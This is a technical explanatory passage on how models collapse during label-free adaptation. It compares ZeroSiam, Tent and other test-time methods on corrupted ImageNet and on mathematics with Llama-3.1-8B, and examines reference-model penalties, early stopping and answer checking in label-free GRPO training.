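With the target at 70%, the loss is lowest when the online probability is about 82%. The online branch can therefore be somewhat more confident than the target, but near-certainty would raise the loss. If the target gave a photograph only a 30% probability of "cat", an online prediction of 99% "cat" would produce a loss of 3.81. Giving the same answer for every image is therefore a poor solution for the online branch as long as the target's predictions still vary.

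The last row shows that the trivial solution is still possible. If both branches give every photograph the same fully confident answer, the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues say the constant answer is ruled out, but their proof assumes that the target branch has not collapsed. The branches share their earlier layers, so updates meant for the online branch also change the target branch.

In practice, the predictor makes this drift less likely. It starts as the identity, which leaves the features unchanged, so the branches agree and the first update is an ordinary entropy step. The predictor then quickly learns simple ways to lower the entropy, such as enlarging the logits or favouring one class. These changes appear in the online branch but not in the target, so the mismatch term begins to oppose them. Chen and colleagues found that the predictor moved further from the identity, and the mismatch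 grew faster, when the stream was more strongly sorted by class.

If the predictor stayed at the identity, the branches would always agree and ZeroSiam would be the same as Tent. A fixed predictor with random changes raised ViT-Base's accuracy on class-sorted photographs from 47.3% with Tent to 60.7%, and a predictor that learned during adaptation raised it to 64.1%. Letting gradients flow through the target branch reduced this to 38.5%, and reduced the accuracy of a group-normalised ResNet-50 from 51.6% to 20.5%.

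### ZeroSiam on images and language

Chen and colleagues tested five image classifiers on the most severe ImageNet corruptions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the networks.

| Method | Shuffled | Sorted by class | One image at a time | Corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 33.5% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 14.3% |
| EATA | 47.5% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 42.9% |
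| DeYO | 43.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% | 38.1% |
| ZeroSiam | 50.1% | 52.9% | 52.5% | 44.2% |

ZeroSiam had the best average in every condition, but its lead was only 1.3 points on mixed corruptions, the longest of these streams at 750,000 photographs. The runs that exposed ETA's collapse were ten times as long, so these results are weaker evidence about very long use. With ZeroSiam, ViT-Base scored 62.6% in the first pass through shuffled data and 65.7% in the fifth, while Tent's accuracy declined.

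ZeroSiam also tolerated bad training examples well. In the test with only misclassified photographs for adaptation, it averaged 52.0%, compared with Tent's 21.7%. ZeroSiam added almost no computing time.

Recovery from a finished collapse was less reliable. After ViT-Base had collapsed under Tent on class-sorted photographs, ZeroSiam restored it on four of seven corruption types. This worked only when the predictor started with random changes, which fits the table of losses, since two identical, fully confident branches produce no gradient with an identity predictor.

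For language, Chen and colleagues adapted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems by minimising the entropy of the first eight tokens of each response.

| Test | Unadapted | Tent | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| CollegeMath | 25.0% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Minerva | 21.0% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

ZeroSiam raised the average by 3.9 points, but much of this came from AIME, where it solved four of the 30 problems instead of one. The average gain on the other three tests was 1.9 points. Tent did not collapse on any of them, so the experiment supports a modest benefit for reasoning but doesn't test whether ZeroSiam prevents collapse in language models.

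### Penalties for leaving a reference model

In label-free reinforcement learning, the anchor is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the form used in GRPO. The penalty for each token is β(ρ − log ρ − 1), where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed, and 0.64β if training has raised it from 20% to 80%.

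GRPO also limits the size of each update, but this limit is relative to the previous version of the model. Many small updates can still move the model far from the reference model, so only the reference penalty keeps it close.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the reward is 1 for one chosen answer and 0 for all others, and that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best solution multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the rewarded answer by e^(1/β). The table applies this to an answer that the reference model gives 40% of the time and to one that it gives once in 1,000 attempts.

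| Penalty weight, β | Common answer, originally 40% | Rare answer, originally 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 96% |

Majority voting rewards an answer only while it is the most common one. With two possible answers, the rare one could therefore stay in the majority only if the penalty weight β were below about 0.145. A slightly stronger penalty would still let the common answer rise above 99%, so in this simple case it could prevent the model from settling on the same answer, such as "1", for every question without blocking ordinary sharpening. However, it would also let a wrong common answer rise just as far.

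Unlike this calculation, GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses. When all the responses agree, their relative rewards are zero and only the penalty acts, pulling the model back until some responses differ again.

He et al. found that collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices, which affected when collapse happened but not whether it did.

### Stopping early and checking answers

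Early stopping is meant to end a run near its peak, on the assumption that the run will eventually fail. But a stopping point that suits one model can be far too late for another. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, while one of He and colleagues' Llama models failed by step 40.

Small training sets limit how far the model moves without requiring a stopping point. He et al. found that their smallest sets never led to collapse, and they recommend label-free rewards for small, specialised sets of problems. They also used the step at which a label-free run collapses to help predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

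The reward can rise while accuracy collapses, so deciding when to stop a run requires evidence other than the reward. The most direct evidence is accuracy on a held-back set of problems with known answers. A small set detects only large changes. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about five percentage points with 100 problems and about two with 500.

True answers can also provide part of the training reward, but they need to be introduced before the model collapses. If every response to a labelled problem is "1" and the correct answer is 12, every response gets a reward of zero. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so it learns nothing from this one. In Grandvalet and Bengio's method, by contrast, the labelled term directly raises the probability of the correct class, even if the model never predicts it.

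Some tasks allow a solution to be checked without a stored answer, because testing a solution is easier than finding one. He et al. tried a reward based on such self-verification and saw sustained improvement without the usual collapse, although they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### When the starting model is wrong

An anchor penalises departures from the original model's predictions even when those predictions are wrong. Suppose the original model labels two tissue images "normal" with 99% confidence, but one of them shows a tumour. Under PeTTA's anchor loss, changing either prediction to 90% "tumour" raises the penalty from 0.06 to 2.28, whether the change corrects a mistake or makes a new one.

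An anchor can be useful even when the starting model is inaccurate. On the medium level of the long benchmark, resetting to a model with 17.3% accuracy gave an average accuracy of 38.9%, because a short period of adaptation after each reset usually helped. On the hard level, where the original model scored 1.5%, the same method reached only 9.6%.

Resets offer little protection when the starting model is already badly skewed and adaptation makes it worse. A reset would have undone the collapse of Nielen and colleagues' tumour classifier, but the restored model would still have missed most of the tumours.
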